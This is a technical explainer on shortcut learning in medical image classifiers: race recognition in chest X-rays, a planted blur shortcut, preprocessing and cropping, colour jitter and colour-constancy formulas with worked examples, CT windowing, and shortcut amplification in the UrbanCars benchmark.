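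The information about race is also spread across the image. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares and trained networks with one square blacked out, or with only one square visible. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives the figures for distinguishing White patients from others. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was removed. With only one square visible, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, but only 0.60 for the middle of the bottom row. The published paper describes most single squares as almost as good as the whole image, which is accurate for the top row but overstated for the rest. Covering the regions highlighted by attribution maps reduced the AUC, but never below 0.67.

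The pattern does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were much weaker and did not generalise to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

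### Acquisition settings and missed disease

Differences between machines do not fully explain the X-ray results, since Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race well after training on images from a single hospital location or type of equipment. But one machine can take images with different settings and positions. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that these technical factors, including the direction from which the X-ray is taken, contribute substantially to race recognition. For example, if a hospital takes more bedside X-rays of one group than another, a network can learn something about race from the view without detecting any difference in the patients' bodies.

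Lotter also reports that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy, an error that can leave a sick person without treatment. Lotter's result matters because it connects the way staff take X-rays to errors in diagnosis, whereas the experiments on recognising race measure only what a network can detect.

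A network that can recognise race might not use it to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, then trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the features contained information about race although nobody had trained the network to find it. However, Sutariya and Petersen describe research by Glocker and colleagues in which diagnostic networks contained about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If so, learning to diagnose disease had added little or no racial information. Glocker and colleagues also found that differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups tended to disappear after they accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

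The experiments by Gichoya and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes. They acknowledge that their study found no new disparities, and their argument depends on combining their results with disparities reported in earlier research.

### A planted shortcut

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network would use a misleading difference in image processing by creating one themselves. They took images from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital and applied a Gaussian filter, which slightly blurs an image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Hospitals use such filters to reduce noise, at strengths that can vary. In the training images, every patient with heart failure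 had one strength of filter and every other patient had another. In the test images, the filter was unrelated to the diagnosis.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three pairs of filters that varied in how easily a network could tell them apart. In the easiest pair, the standard deviations that set the width of the blur were 0.4 and 0.5, presumably in pixels, so the difference would be hard to see in an image 512 pixels wide. The table shows how well a network could identify the filter and the AUC for heart failure under three training methods.

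| | Hard pair | Moderate pair | Easy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the filter | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Heart failure: network pretrained on photographs, all layers retrained | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Heart failure: network also pretrained on X-rays, all layers retrained | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Heart failure: network then trained on pneumonia, only last layer retrained | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

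A network trained on images without the misleading link had an AUC of 0.82. The network pretrained only on photographs did far worse with every pair, but some of that gap may be due to its lack of pretraining on X-rays. The network in the third row gives cleaner evidence because the patients and the pretraining stayed the same as the filter became easier to identify. Its AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.59, little better than chance, even though the processing difference was almost invisible.

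The last row shows Jabbour and colleagues' proposed remedy. They first trained the network to diagnose pneumonia on data where the filter did not predict the label, then froze everything except the last layer before training it on heart failure. This limited but did not eliminate the network's ability to learn the shortcut. When they introduced a strong link between the filter and pneumonia, the advantage largely disappeared for the moderate and easy pairs.

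Blurring changes sharpness and local contrast, not overall brightness, so this is only indirect evidence about brightness. The perfect link between filter and diagnosis is also more extreme than in most real datasets. But the researchers had already increased contrast with histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's grey levels more evenly over the available range. Standardising the distribution of greys therefore doesn't guarantee that other traces of processing will disappear.

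The study also tested links with patients' characteristics. When every training patient with heart failure was of one sex and every other patient was of the other, the output of the network pretrained on photographs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 but heart failure with an AUC of only 0.59. The AUC for race was 0.66, lower than in Gichoya and colleagues' study. Only 9% of the patients were Black, so the test set contained roughly two dozen Black patients, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79.

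### Equalising, masking and cropping

If hospitals process their images differently, a developer can try to make the images more alike before training. Sutariya and Petersen compared three ways of doing this. The first was contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), which divides an image into small tiles and counts the pixels at each grey level in each tile. It caps the highest counts and spreads the excess over the other levels to limit how much it amplifies noise. It then uses these counts to redistribute the greys in each tile, and blends smoothly between tiles to hide their boundaries.

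The other two methods, lung masking and lung cropping, removed parts of the image. Masking hid everything outside the lungs except a margin around them, and cropping cut the image to a rectangle that contained both lungs. Cropping keeps more irrelevant tissue but avoids the artificial edges that a mask creates.

For each method, the researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to detect disease. They then froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race, as Banerjee and colleagues had done. They tested both tasks on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and on CheXpert, and repeated everything with five random starting points.

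| Method | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra processing | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

Adjusting the contrast did not affect race recognition. Masking reduced it most on CheXpert but also made the diagnoses worse. Cropping reduced race recognition less but barely worsened the diagnoses, so Sutariya and Petersen recommend it for reducing racial shortcut learning.

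The results support a narrower conclusion, because race was as easy to recognise on MIMIC-CXR after cropping as before, so the information was still in the network. The fall on CheXpert may mean only that the layer trained to read this information transferred less well to another hospital's images. The experiment also tests whether race can be recovered from a network's features, not whether the network uses race to diagnose disease.

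Differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups matter more directly to patients than race recognition does, and they did not change in step with it. On CheXpert, the average difference in AUC was 0.078 without extra processing and 0.079 with masking, although masking had made race hardest to recognise. CLAHE left race recognition unchanged but lowered the difference to 0.071. Cropping gave the smallest difference on CheXpert, 0.068, but the largest on MIMIC-CXR, 0.035 compared with 0.033 without processing. The researchers give no margins of error for these differences, and some are small enough to be noise.

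Even without extra processing, race was much harder to recognise here than in Banerjee and colleagues' disease network. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, and sampled their MIMIC-CXR test images so that the diseases were similarly common in every racial group. They also rotated and flipped the training images at random, partly because an earlier study, *Drop the shortcuts*, had linked augmentation to weaker recognition of demographics. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which choice mattered most, but preprocessing may have had less of a shortcut left to remove.

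### Where radiology images do have colour

Some radiology images contain real colour. Doppler ultrasound measures blood flow and overlays it on the greyscale image, usually in red for flow towards the probe and blue for flow away from it. These colours can help with a diagnosis, but their presence may also reflect the operator's decision to use Doppler. If staff switch it on mainly when a lump looks suspicious, a network can learn to treat any coloured overlay as a sign of cancer, whatever the blood flow shows. Coloured measurement marks could create the same problem, as surgical ink can in skin photographs.

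Converting the image to greyscale would not solve this, because the overlay or mark would keep its shape and a network could still detect it. Some of the information about blood flow would also be harder to read. With a common conversion formula, pure red becomes a dark grey with a value of 76 and pure blue becomes 29.

Photographs of X-ray films can also have a tint, from the lightbox behind the film, the room lighting or the phone's camera. If the photographed films and the direct digital images in a dataset come from hospitals with different rates of disease, the tint could predict the diagnosis, as the camera's yellow tint did in the two-clinic example. Gichoya and colleagues tested race recognition on CheXphoto, which contains photographic versions of CheXpert images. Performance fell but stayed above chance, so some of the signal remained after a major change in how the images were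 captured. They did not test the effect of tint, and these examples of colour shortcuts remain inferences from how the images are made.

Developers sometimes add colour to greyscale scans so that a network pretrained on colour photographs can make better use of them. For CT, they can apply a different window to each of the red, green and blue channels, so that one image shows the lungs, soft tissue and bone at suitable contrast. Morra and colleagues note that this doesn't transfer to X-rays, because the same raw value can represent different tissues in different images.

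They instead trained a small network to colour X-rays in whatever way most improved the diagnosis of five conditions on CheXpert. In the first stage, they froze the larger network that extracts visual features and trained only the colouring network and the final classification layer. Colouring raised the AUC from 0.784 for ordinary greyscale copies to 0.834 with a frozen ResNet-18, and from 0.786 to 0.843 with a frozen DenseNet-121. The benefit nearly vanished when they trained the entire system. The ResNet-18 reached 0.896 with colouring and 0.889 without, and the difference was not statistically significant for either network.

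The colouring network receives only the grey pixels, so its colours cannot add information about the patient. They make existing patterns easier for a frozen network to recognise, and those patterns could include a hospital's characteristic brightness as well as fluid in the lungs. Training rewards any colouring that improves the prediction, so a higher AUC on CheXpert does not show which kind of pattern the colours brought out.

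### Information outside a breast lesion

A classifier may also be able to predict a diagnosis from parts of a scan outside the lesion. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 780 breast ultrasound images, each labelled normal, benign or malignant. They trained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into square patches and combines them into one summary. They then gave the network three versions of each image: the original, the lesion alone and the background alone.

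To measure how clearly the network separated the diagnoses, they calculated a silhouette score from its summaries. For each image, *a* is the average distance to other images with the same label, and *b* is the average distance to images in the nearest other class. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all images. It is close to 1 when the classes form tight, separate groups and close to 0 when they overlap. The original images scored 0.751 and the backgrounds alone 0.631, but the lesions alone scored only 0.250.

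A second test identified the patch most similar to the transformer's summary of the whole image. This patch fell inside a box around the lesion in only 7.1% of cases, compared with 69.0% for the most important region in a ResNet-50, an older type of network. Yet the transformer was slightly more accurate, at 88.8% compared with 86.2%. Similarity doesn't prove that a patch influenced the diagnosis, so the silhouette scores are more direct evidence that information about the label lies outside the lesion.

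Even those scores may be flawed, because cutting out a lesion leaves a hole with the same outline, and an irregular outline is itself a sign of cancer. Normal images have no lesion to remove, so the network could also identify them by the absence of a hole. The score for lesions alone may be low partly because the network is unfamiliar with images that contain almost nothing else.

The area outside the outline can also contain signs of the disease. Many breast cancers cast a dark shadow on the tissue behind them, while fluid-filled cysts often make it look brighter. A stricter test would cover the same large area in every image, including the normal ones, to hide the outline and most of the shadow. If the network could still separate the diagnoses, a shortcut in the background would be a much more likely explanation.

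## What colour augmentation changes and what it leaves

Colour jitter applies the same formula to every pixel of an image, so it can change all the colours and still keep most of the differences between regions. Developers usually run it with a tool such as *ColorJitter* in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. For each training image, the tool picks random settings for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, then makes the four changes in random order. A brightness range of 0.4 means that brightness is multiplied by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, with every value equally likely, and contrast and saturation work the same way. The hue range can go up to 0.5, which allows a shift of up to half a turn around the colour wheel in either direction.

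### The formulas

Each pixel has a grey value *g* = 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*, in which green counts most because human eyes are most sensitive to it. The average of *g* over the whole image is *m*. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*, a random factor *f* turns a channel value *x* into a new value *x*′:

- brightness: *x*′ = *f* *x*
- contrast: *x*′ = *f* *x* + (1 − *f*) *m*
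- saturation: *x*′ = *f* *x* + (1 − *f*) *g*
- greyscale: *x*′ = *g* in all three channels, the same as a saturation factor of 0.

The software clips results to the range 0 to 255. To change hue, it converts the image to HSV, adds the same angle to every pixel's hue, leaves saturation and value unchanged, and converts the image back.

Channel scaling, another common augmentation, multiplies the three channels by separate factors, (*R*′, *G*′, *B*′) = (*aR*, *bG*, *cB*), to imitate a new light source. ColorJitter does not include it. If a lamp gives off 25% less blue light, a camera records roughly 25% less blue at every pixel.

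Suppose 30% of an image is a lesion with the colour (120, 80, 60) and the rest is skin with the colour (220, 170, 150). The lesion's grey value is 36 + 47 + 7 = 90, the skin's is 183, and the image average is 155. A saturation factor of 0.5 moves each channel halfway towards the pixel's own grey, so the lesion's red value becomes (120 + 90) / 2 = 105. The table shows this and the other operations.

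| Operation | Lesion | Skin | Difference in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (120, 80, 60) | (220, 170, 150) | 93 |
| Brightness, factor 0.8 | (96, 64, 48) | (176, 136, 120) | 74 |
| Contrast, factor 0.5 | (137, 117, 107) | (187, 162, 152) | 46 |
| Saturation, factor 0.5 | (105, 85, 75) | (201, 176, 166) | 93 |
| Hue, +36° | (120, 116, 60) | (220, 212, 150) | 97 |
| Blue channel × 0.75 | (120, 80, 45) | (220, 170, 113) | 90 |
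| Greyscale | (90, 90, 90) | (183, 183, 183) | 93 |

The same setting can have different effects in different software. Kornia, another image library, offers both this blend with grey and a version that scales the saturation in HSV. Halving the saturation in HSV keeps the largest channel fixed and turns the lesion into (120, 100, 90), noticeably lighter than the (105, 85, 75) produced by the blend. If a study reports only the size of its saturation range, readers therefore can't be sure exactly what its training images looked like.

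### Contrast and coloured objects survive

In every row of the table, the colours change but the lesion stays darker than the skin. This follows from the formulas. Brightness and contrast changes multiply the difference between two pixels by *f*, apart from clipping at 0 or 255. A saturation change keeps every pixel's grey value, because the three weights add up to 1. Channel scaling keeps the ratio between two pixels in each channel, so the lesion's blue value is 40% of the skin's before and after scaling. Only a contrast factor close to 0 would hide the lesion, along with everything else in the image.

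*DDI-CoCo* investigated reliance on the colour difference between a lesion and the surrounding skin. A network can still rely on this difference when it is trained with colour augmentation. Contrast jitter makes the size of the difference less reliable, but a lesion that is darker than the skin stays darker.

Coloured objects remain visible after colour jitter for the same reason. A blue calibration patch of (40, 90, 200) becomes (64, 89, 144) at a saturation factor of 0.5, which is still bluer than the skin next to it. In greyscale it is a darker disc, with a value of 88 against 183 for the skin. Jitter may stop a network from associating this particular blue with the label "benign", but the network can still associate the label with a disc beside the lesion.

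Greyscale conversion can erase a region when its colour and the surrounding colour have the same grey value. A red patch of (205, 118, 105) on skin of (180, 130, 110) is easy to see in colour, but both become a grey of 143. A rash could disappear while a ruler or an ink mark stayed visible.

### Why random colour lowers reliance on it

Cross-entropy loss penalises a network for changing its answer when only the colour changes. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when an image is yellowish and 0.5 when it is neutral. If augmentation produces both versions equally often, the average loss is (0.11 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.40. A network that gave 0.7 both times would have the same average probability but a loss of 0.36. Because −log *p* is convex, the average loss is higher for any two unequal probabilities than for their mean, so training favours answers that do not vary with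 colour.

However, this pressure only works within the range of colours that augmentation produces from each image. The skin pixel photographed by the two cameras in the first section had a hue of 17° without the tint and 30° with it. If hue jitter shifts each picture by at most 5°, the two ranges don't overlap, and a network can give steady answers within each range while still rating yellow images as more suspicious. With shifts of up to 18°, the ranges overlap, but the best rule based on hue would still identify the camera 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With shifts of up to 36°, it would do so 59% of the time. Only jitter across the full colour wheel removes the information from hue completely, and the yellow camera's higher saturation would still be a clue.

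Augmentation can help even when it only partly randomises a misleading feature. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes experiments in which a line was added to pictures of cats and dogs, in one position for cats and another for dogs, and augmentation then varied those positions. In some tests, the positions for cats and dogs still didn't overlap, so the line still identified the animal, but augmentation improved accuracy on pictures without a line. The paper concludes that augmentation made the misleading feature harder to learn without eliminating it.

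### Two conditions

Random colour changes improve a classifier only if they vary the misleading property and the label remains correct. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) explains both conditions in causal terms. Ideally, a developer would intervene in the real world, for instance by photographing the same lesions with many cameras. Augmentation simulates this from existing images, but the simulation is valid only if it changes features that depend on the image's source and preserves those caused by the disease.

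*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) notes that some features, such as the recorded blue-grey of a melanoma, depend on both the disease and the source. It recommends targeted augmentation, which randomises features that depend only on the source and preserves any that also help with the diagnosis. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) divides features the same way.

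The 2023 paper gives stain colour jitter for microscope images of lymph nodes as one example of targeted augmentation. This is reasonable if the diagnosis depends mostly on the shape and arrangement of the cells, since much of the variation in colour then comes from staining recipes. Colour jitter is harder to justify for skin images because it randomises both the camera's tint and the colour of the pigment. *MedDiffuseMix* (2026) describes conventional changes to colour and intensity as usually "label-agnostic and anatomy-agnostic".

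The blue-grey area from the first section, (90, 95, 120), has a hue of 230°. A shift of 18° either way leaves it blue, but a shift of 150°, which a full-range hue setting allows, turns it into (120, 100, 90), a dull brown like that of many harmless moles. The image is still labelled "melanoma". A shift of 180° also turns the ordinary brown lesion in the table slate blue, at (60, 100, 120). A network trained on such images would learn to treat blue and brown pigment as equivalent.

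Holding the hue constant doesn't fully preserve this sign, because blue-grey is already weakly saturated. A saturation factor of 0.5 turns it into (93, 96, 108), which is close to neutral grey.

Redness depends on much smaller differences in hue. The red patch above has a hue of 8° and the surrounding skin 17°, so a shift of 9° gives the patch the hue of healthy skin. The shift applies to the whole image, so the patch remains redder than its surroundings, and a network can still use that difference if both are in the picture. In a close-up filled by the rash, there is no surrounding skin for comparison, so hue jitter removes most of the evidence while keeping the label, which makes the image a false accept.

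Outside medicine, researchers limit hue changes when colour matters to the task. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions about coloured objects, varies saturation, brightness and contrast but leaves hue unchanged. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) limits hue shifts to about 10° because the car's colour is the label. By contrast, *Controllable Latent Space Augmentation for Digital Pathology* (2025) draws hue shifts from the entire colour wheel for stained tissue. Dermatology lies between these cases, and the right limit probably depends on the diagnosis.

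Direct evidence that hue shifts corrupt skin labels is weak. In *Colour augmentation for improved semi-supervised semantic segmentation*, French and Mackiewicz (2021) trained networks to outline lesions in ISIC images, most of which had no labels. On the unlabelled images, training rewarded consistent predictions when an image was changed. A network can achieve this by sorting individual pixels by colour without recognising any object, and colour jitter is meant to block that shortcut. Jitter consistently improved results on everyday photographs with their main network, but results on skin were mixed, and two of the five training methods did clearly worse. French and Mackiewicz suspect that some of the colour changes altered the correct answer, since colour helps to separate lesion from skin. But turning off hue shifts for those two methods did not improve the results, so either another component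 of the jitter was responsible or the explanation is wrong.

### Removing the tint

Colour normalisation takes the opposite approach, mapping every image to one standard appearance in both training and use so that a network has less variation to exploit. Many methods rely on colour constancy, which means estimating the colour of the light and removing its effect. The term comes from human vision, in which a white shirt looks white under both a yellow lamp and a blue sky.

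A popular method for skin images, Shades of Gray, estimates the light in each channel *c* as

*e*<sub>c</sub> = (1/*k*) × (mean of *I*<sub>c</sub>^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *I*<sub>c</sub> is the channel's value at each pixel and *k* scales the three estimates so that their squares add up to 1. With *p* = 1 this is the Gray World method, which uses plain averages and assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey. With a very large *p* it approaches max-RGB, which uses only the brightest value in each channel. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) gives the formula and shows it removing a blue cast from a dermoscopic image, with the lesion standing out more clearly afterwards. A review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer* (2019), cites research in which such methods improved the classification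 of skin images from several sources.

Gray World would remove the tint in the two-clinic example almost perfectly. If a camera records blue at three quarters of its normal strength, the average blue value falls to three quarters, and dividing by that average cancels the change. The correction works even for a tint that never appeared in the training images, which is an advantage over augmentation.

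Skin isn't grey, so Gray World treats the skin's own colour as a tint and corrects for it. The image in the table has an average colour of (190, 143, 123) and an overall average of 152, so the method divides red by 1.25, green by 0.94 and blue by 0.81. This turns the skin from (220, 170, 150) into (176, 181, 185), a faint blue-grey. If the lesion filled 70% of the image instead of 30%, the same skin would become (168, 182, 198), which is visibly bluer. The background would then contain information about the lesion's size that was not there before. A rash that filled the frame would lose its redness, as it could under hue jitter, but this would happen in every image and not only in some training copies.

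Normalisation must also work reliably on each new patient. If the estimate of the light is wrong, the classifier receives a wrongly coloured image. Augmentation requires no estimate when the classifier is in use, but the classifier must learn to handle the tint without correction.

### Borrowing the light from another image

Normalisation and augmentation can also work together. Galdran, Alvarez-Gila and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Color Augmentation Techniques for Deep Skin Image Analysis*, used Shades of Gray to estimate the light in each of 2,000 ISIC training images and removed it. Each time the network trained on an image, the software chose one of the 2,000 estimates at random and applied it to the corrected image through channel scaling. The calculation is

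*I*<sub>new</sub> = (*I* / *τ*) × *τ*′,

where *τ* is the image's own estimated light and *τ*′ is the borrowed one. If the two are the same, the original image comes back. They also applied a random gamma correction, which raises pixel values to a power close to 1, to imitate differences in how cameras process brightness.

This meets the requirement to vary the misleading property better than ordinary jitter does. In the two-clinic data, half of the estimated lights would be yellow and half neutral. Every lesion, benign or malignant, would be equally likely to get either one, so the tint would no longer predict the diagnosis. The colours are also more realistic than those from a random hue shift, because each tint comes from a real photograph.

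The method inherits the errors of Shades of Gray. Most of the light colours that algorithm estimated were reddish or yellowish, and Galdran and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes have mistaken skin colour for coloured light. When that happens, the augmentation transfers one patient's skin colour to another's image. This could weaken a shortcut based on skin tone, but it could also remove redness caused by disease or add redness to healthy skin. The paper does not compare results with and without colour augmentation, so it cannot show how much the method helped.

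Saha, Prasad and Thabit (2020) objected in *Leveraging Adaptive Color Augmentation in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a borrowed light could differ so much from the original that it produced oversaturated, artificial colours. Their adaptive version uses Gray World and accepts a new light only if it passes two checks. Its distance from the image's own light in RGB must be 40% of the distance to the most different light in the dataset, so that the change is noticeable but not extreme. The new image's average saturation must also be between 15 and 115, which covers most of the original images. If a light fails either check, the software tries another.

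These checks exclude implausible colours but don't test whether the label is still correct. A melanoma whose blue-grey area has turned brown can still have ordinary saturation. The upper limit also keeps the augmented copies from reaching the saturation of a smaller group of highly saturated original images, centred near 140. If those images came mostly from one camera, a model could still use their saturation to identify it.

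Saha and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of original and altered images, which leaves part of any shortcut in place. In the two-clinic data, random tints in the altered half would lower the share of malignant images from 80% to 62.5% among yellow images and raise it from 10% to 27.5% among neutral ones. The tint would predict malignancy less well, but a network would still lower its loss by using it.

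A more recent method borrows contrast as well as tint. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, match each colour channel of an image to that of another training image:

*x*′ = (*x* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>) × *σ*<sub>s</sub> / *σ*<sub>c</sub> + *μ*<sub>s</sub>,

where *μ*<sub>c</sub> and *σ*<sub>c</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the image's channel and *μ*<sub>s</sub> and *σ*<sub>s</sub> are those of the other image. They call the method Colorist and apply it to 30% of the images during training. Because it cannot move or invent structures, unlike a generative network, they describe it as preserving "diagnostic anatomy by construction".

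That is true of shape but not of colour. If the skin image in the table also contained a small blue-grey area of (90, 95, 120), and the other image had the same standard deviations but a yellower average of (200, 150, 100), the area would become (100, 102, 97). It would keep its outline but would no longer be blue.

### Changing intensity in scans

Hue and saturation changes have no effect on a radiograph, because every pixel is grey. The radiology equivalents are changes to brightness, contrast, gamma and, for CT, the display window. In mammography, *MamaDino* (2026) uses random brightness changes to imitate differences in exposure and breast thickness, and random contrast changes to imitate differences in processing between manufacturers and hospitals.

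Gamma correction raises each intensity *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power *γ*, so that *i*′ = *i*^*γ*. With *γ* = 0.7, a dark value of 0.2 rises to 0.32, while a bright value of 0.8 rises only to 0.86. Black and white stay fixed, and darker tissue remains darker than brighter tissue. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), which describes the widely used nnU-Net system, also applies gamma to the inverted image, (1 − *i*′) = (1 − *i*)^*γ*, so that bright areas change more than dark ones. A CT study, *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography* (2025), lists a *γ* range of 0.7 to 1.5 in its nnU-Net settings.

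In CT, it matters whether augmentation changes the intensities before or after windowing. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2025) points out that popular systems change them afterwards, when windowing has clipped them. With the soft-tissue window described earlier, everything above 240 Hounsfield units becomes pure white, including bone at 700. If the software then multiplies brightness by 0.8, bone appears in the grey normally used for tissue at 160 units, which no scanner setting would produce.

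Their alternative, random windowing, chooses the window's centre and width at random before clipping. Moving the centre from 40 to 140 units darkens soft tissue, as a brightness change would, but keeps bone white. Tissue at 250 units, which the original window would have clipped to white, now has a value of 0.78 and is distinguishable from bone.

The label must stay true here too, because Hounsfield units measure a physical property of the tissue. Østmo and colleagues also tested a version that varied the window but preserved the units. Training with it produced less accurate outlines of liver tumours than training with the version that altered the units. This is probably because the patients had received a contrast agent, which brightens the liver by an amount that depends on the timing of the scan, so the exact values were already unreliable. Østmo and colleagues suggest that preserving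 the units may be better for scans without a contrast agent.

Like colour jitter, these operations act on the whole image and keep lighter areas lighter than darker ones. *Local Gamma Augmentation for Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation on MRI* (2024) instead applies gamma only inside the stroke lesion, which changes the lesion's contrast with the surrounding brain. This requires an outline of the lesion in every training image.

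## Why changing colour can move the regions a model relies on

Colour augmentation makes colour a less reliable guide to the label, but a network can still use anything else in the picture. If its new evidence lies somewhere else, an attribution map of the same image should change. The argument has five steps:

1. A prediction combines several cues.
2. Those cues lie in different parts of the image.
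3. Randomising colour during training lowers the weight of colour cues.
4. The remaining cues then make up a larger share of the evidence.
5. The attended region therefore moves towards them.

The argument is about two networks given the same image, one trained with colour augmentation and one without. A single network's map can also move when the image changes. In an example from Attia and Mukherjee, an ordinary classifier's map moves from the lesion to the background after the background's tone changes.

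### How well each step holds

Most classifiers probably combine cues. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, the darkness of the lesion, the number of colours in it and the tint of the background all affected the scores. In the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues with synthetic shapes, however, two of the three types of network used colour and practically nothing else. Augmentation would force such a network to find a replacement for colour, not just adjust the balance between cues, and the region it relies on could change completely.

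The cues don't always lie in different places. A ruler at the edge of the frame is well away from the mole, but the mole's pigment and texture occupy the same pixels, so a network that switched from pigment to texture could have almost the same map. A camera's tint has no particular location. If it adds the same evidence everywhere, removing it lowers every region's score equally and doesn't change which region scores highest. The map would become less diffuse, but its peak could stay where it was.

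Randomising colour makes a model rely less on colour only if the changes are wide enough to hide the difference between cameras, as the hue calculation in the previous section showed. It may also fail to move the map off a coloured object such as a patch, because the network can switch from using the patch's colour to using its outline.

When a network relies less on colour, the other cues automatically make up a larger share of what it relies on. But a larger share doesn't mean that the network uses those cues more. Software often rescales each map so that its highest score is 1. If a patch had the highest score and that score falls, a ruler will look brighter on the new map even if the ruler's contribution hasn't changed. The network may also have replaced colour with something that has no consistent location. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that very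 large networks may memorise the training images that lack a shortcut instead of learning the relevant features.

The region a model relies on is therefore most likely to move when the colour cue occupies a small area and another predictive cue lies far from it. How much movement researchers find also depends on the type of map they use and how they compare two maps.

### When the map should move

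A shift in the regions a model relies on can be good or bad, depending on where the colour cue was and whether it was a sign of disease. The table applies the five steps to the possible combinations. Its last column is inferred rather than measured.

| Colour cue | Example | Desired change | Would the map move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lesion, diagnostic | Blue-grey pigment in a melanoma | Keep using it | Possibly, to the lesion's border or out of the lesion, which would be a loss |
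| Inside the lesion, misleading | A camera's tint on the lesion | Stop using it | Perhaps not, because the lesion's texture occupies the same pixels |
| Outside the lesion, diagnostic | Redness in the skin around an infected wound | Keep using it | Possibly, towards the wound, which would look like an improvement but lose evidence |
| Outside the lesion, misleading | A calibration patch, or the tone of healthy skin | Stop using it | It should move to the lesion, but it may move to a ruler or stay on the patch's outline |

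The regions a model relies on may need to move, because the original map may have been wrong. If a network trained without augmentation relied on a calibration patch, its map included the patch and should change. A method that rewards keeping the map the same would then preserve the shortcut too. However stable its maps were, a retrained classifier that still depended on the patch would keep missing cancers photographed beside one, as the classifier of Nauta and colleagues did.

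This objection is correct, so preserving attention can't be a goal on its own. It is useful only when there is reason to trust the original region, such as a doctor's outline of the lesion together with a counterfactual test showing that changing the background has no effect. The outline alone is not enough, because a network can also pick up a camera's tint inside the outline.

### Shortcuts that grow when another shrinks

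A network that stops using one shortcut may rely more on another, and its map could then highlight that one instead. Researchers have tested such shifts most directly outside medicine. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds, with a second object beside each car. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, and the object also matched it in 95%, so a sedan usually stood on a city street near something like a stop sign.

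A ResNet-50 with standard training was 97.6% accurate on images with the same pattern. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type of car.

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Balanced by object only | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
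| Balanced by background only | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With standard training, two misleading cues together did far more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the idea that the network combined its evidence. A misleading background did less harm when the object and the car still indicated the correct class.

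CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that replaces a rectangle of one training image with part of another, reduced reliance on the object but roughly tripled the damage from a misleading background. The balanced methods discard training images until every combination of car and cue is equally common. Balancing by the object alone nearly quadrupled the damage from the background, and balancing by the background alone more than tripled the damage from the object. Balancing by both avoided these increases, but the rarest combinations had only about ten images each, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 71.1%.

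Each figure is an average of six runs, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), so these increases are too large to dismiss as chance. Li and colleagues also count much smaller changes as amplification, including a drop of 16.0 points instead of 15.3, which could easily be noise.

Amplification can be avoided. Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each type of altered image. Another layer estimates which type a new image resembles and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. The method reduced reliance on both cues, but the developer has to know in advance which shortcuts to alter, and the main concern with colour augmentation in medicine is unknown shortcuts.

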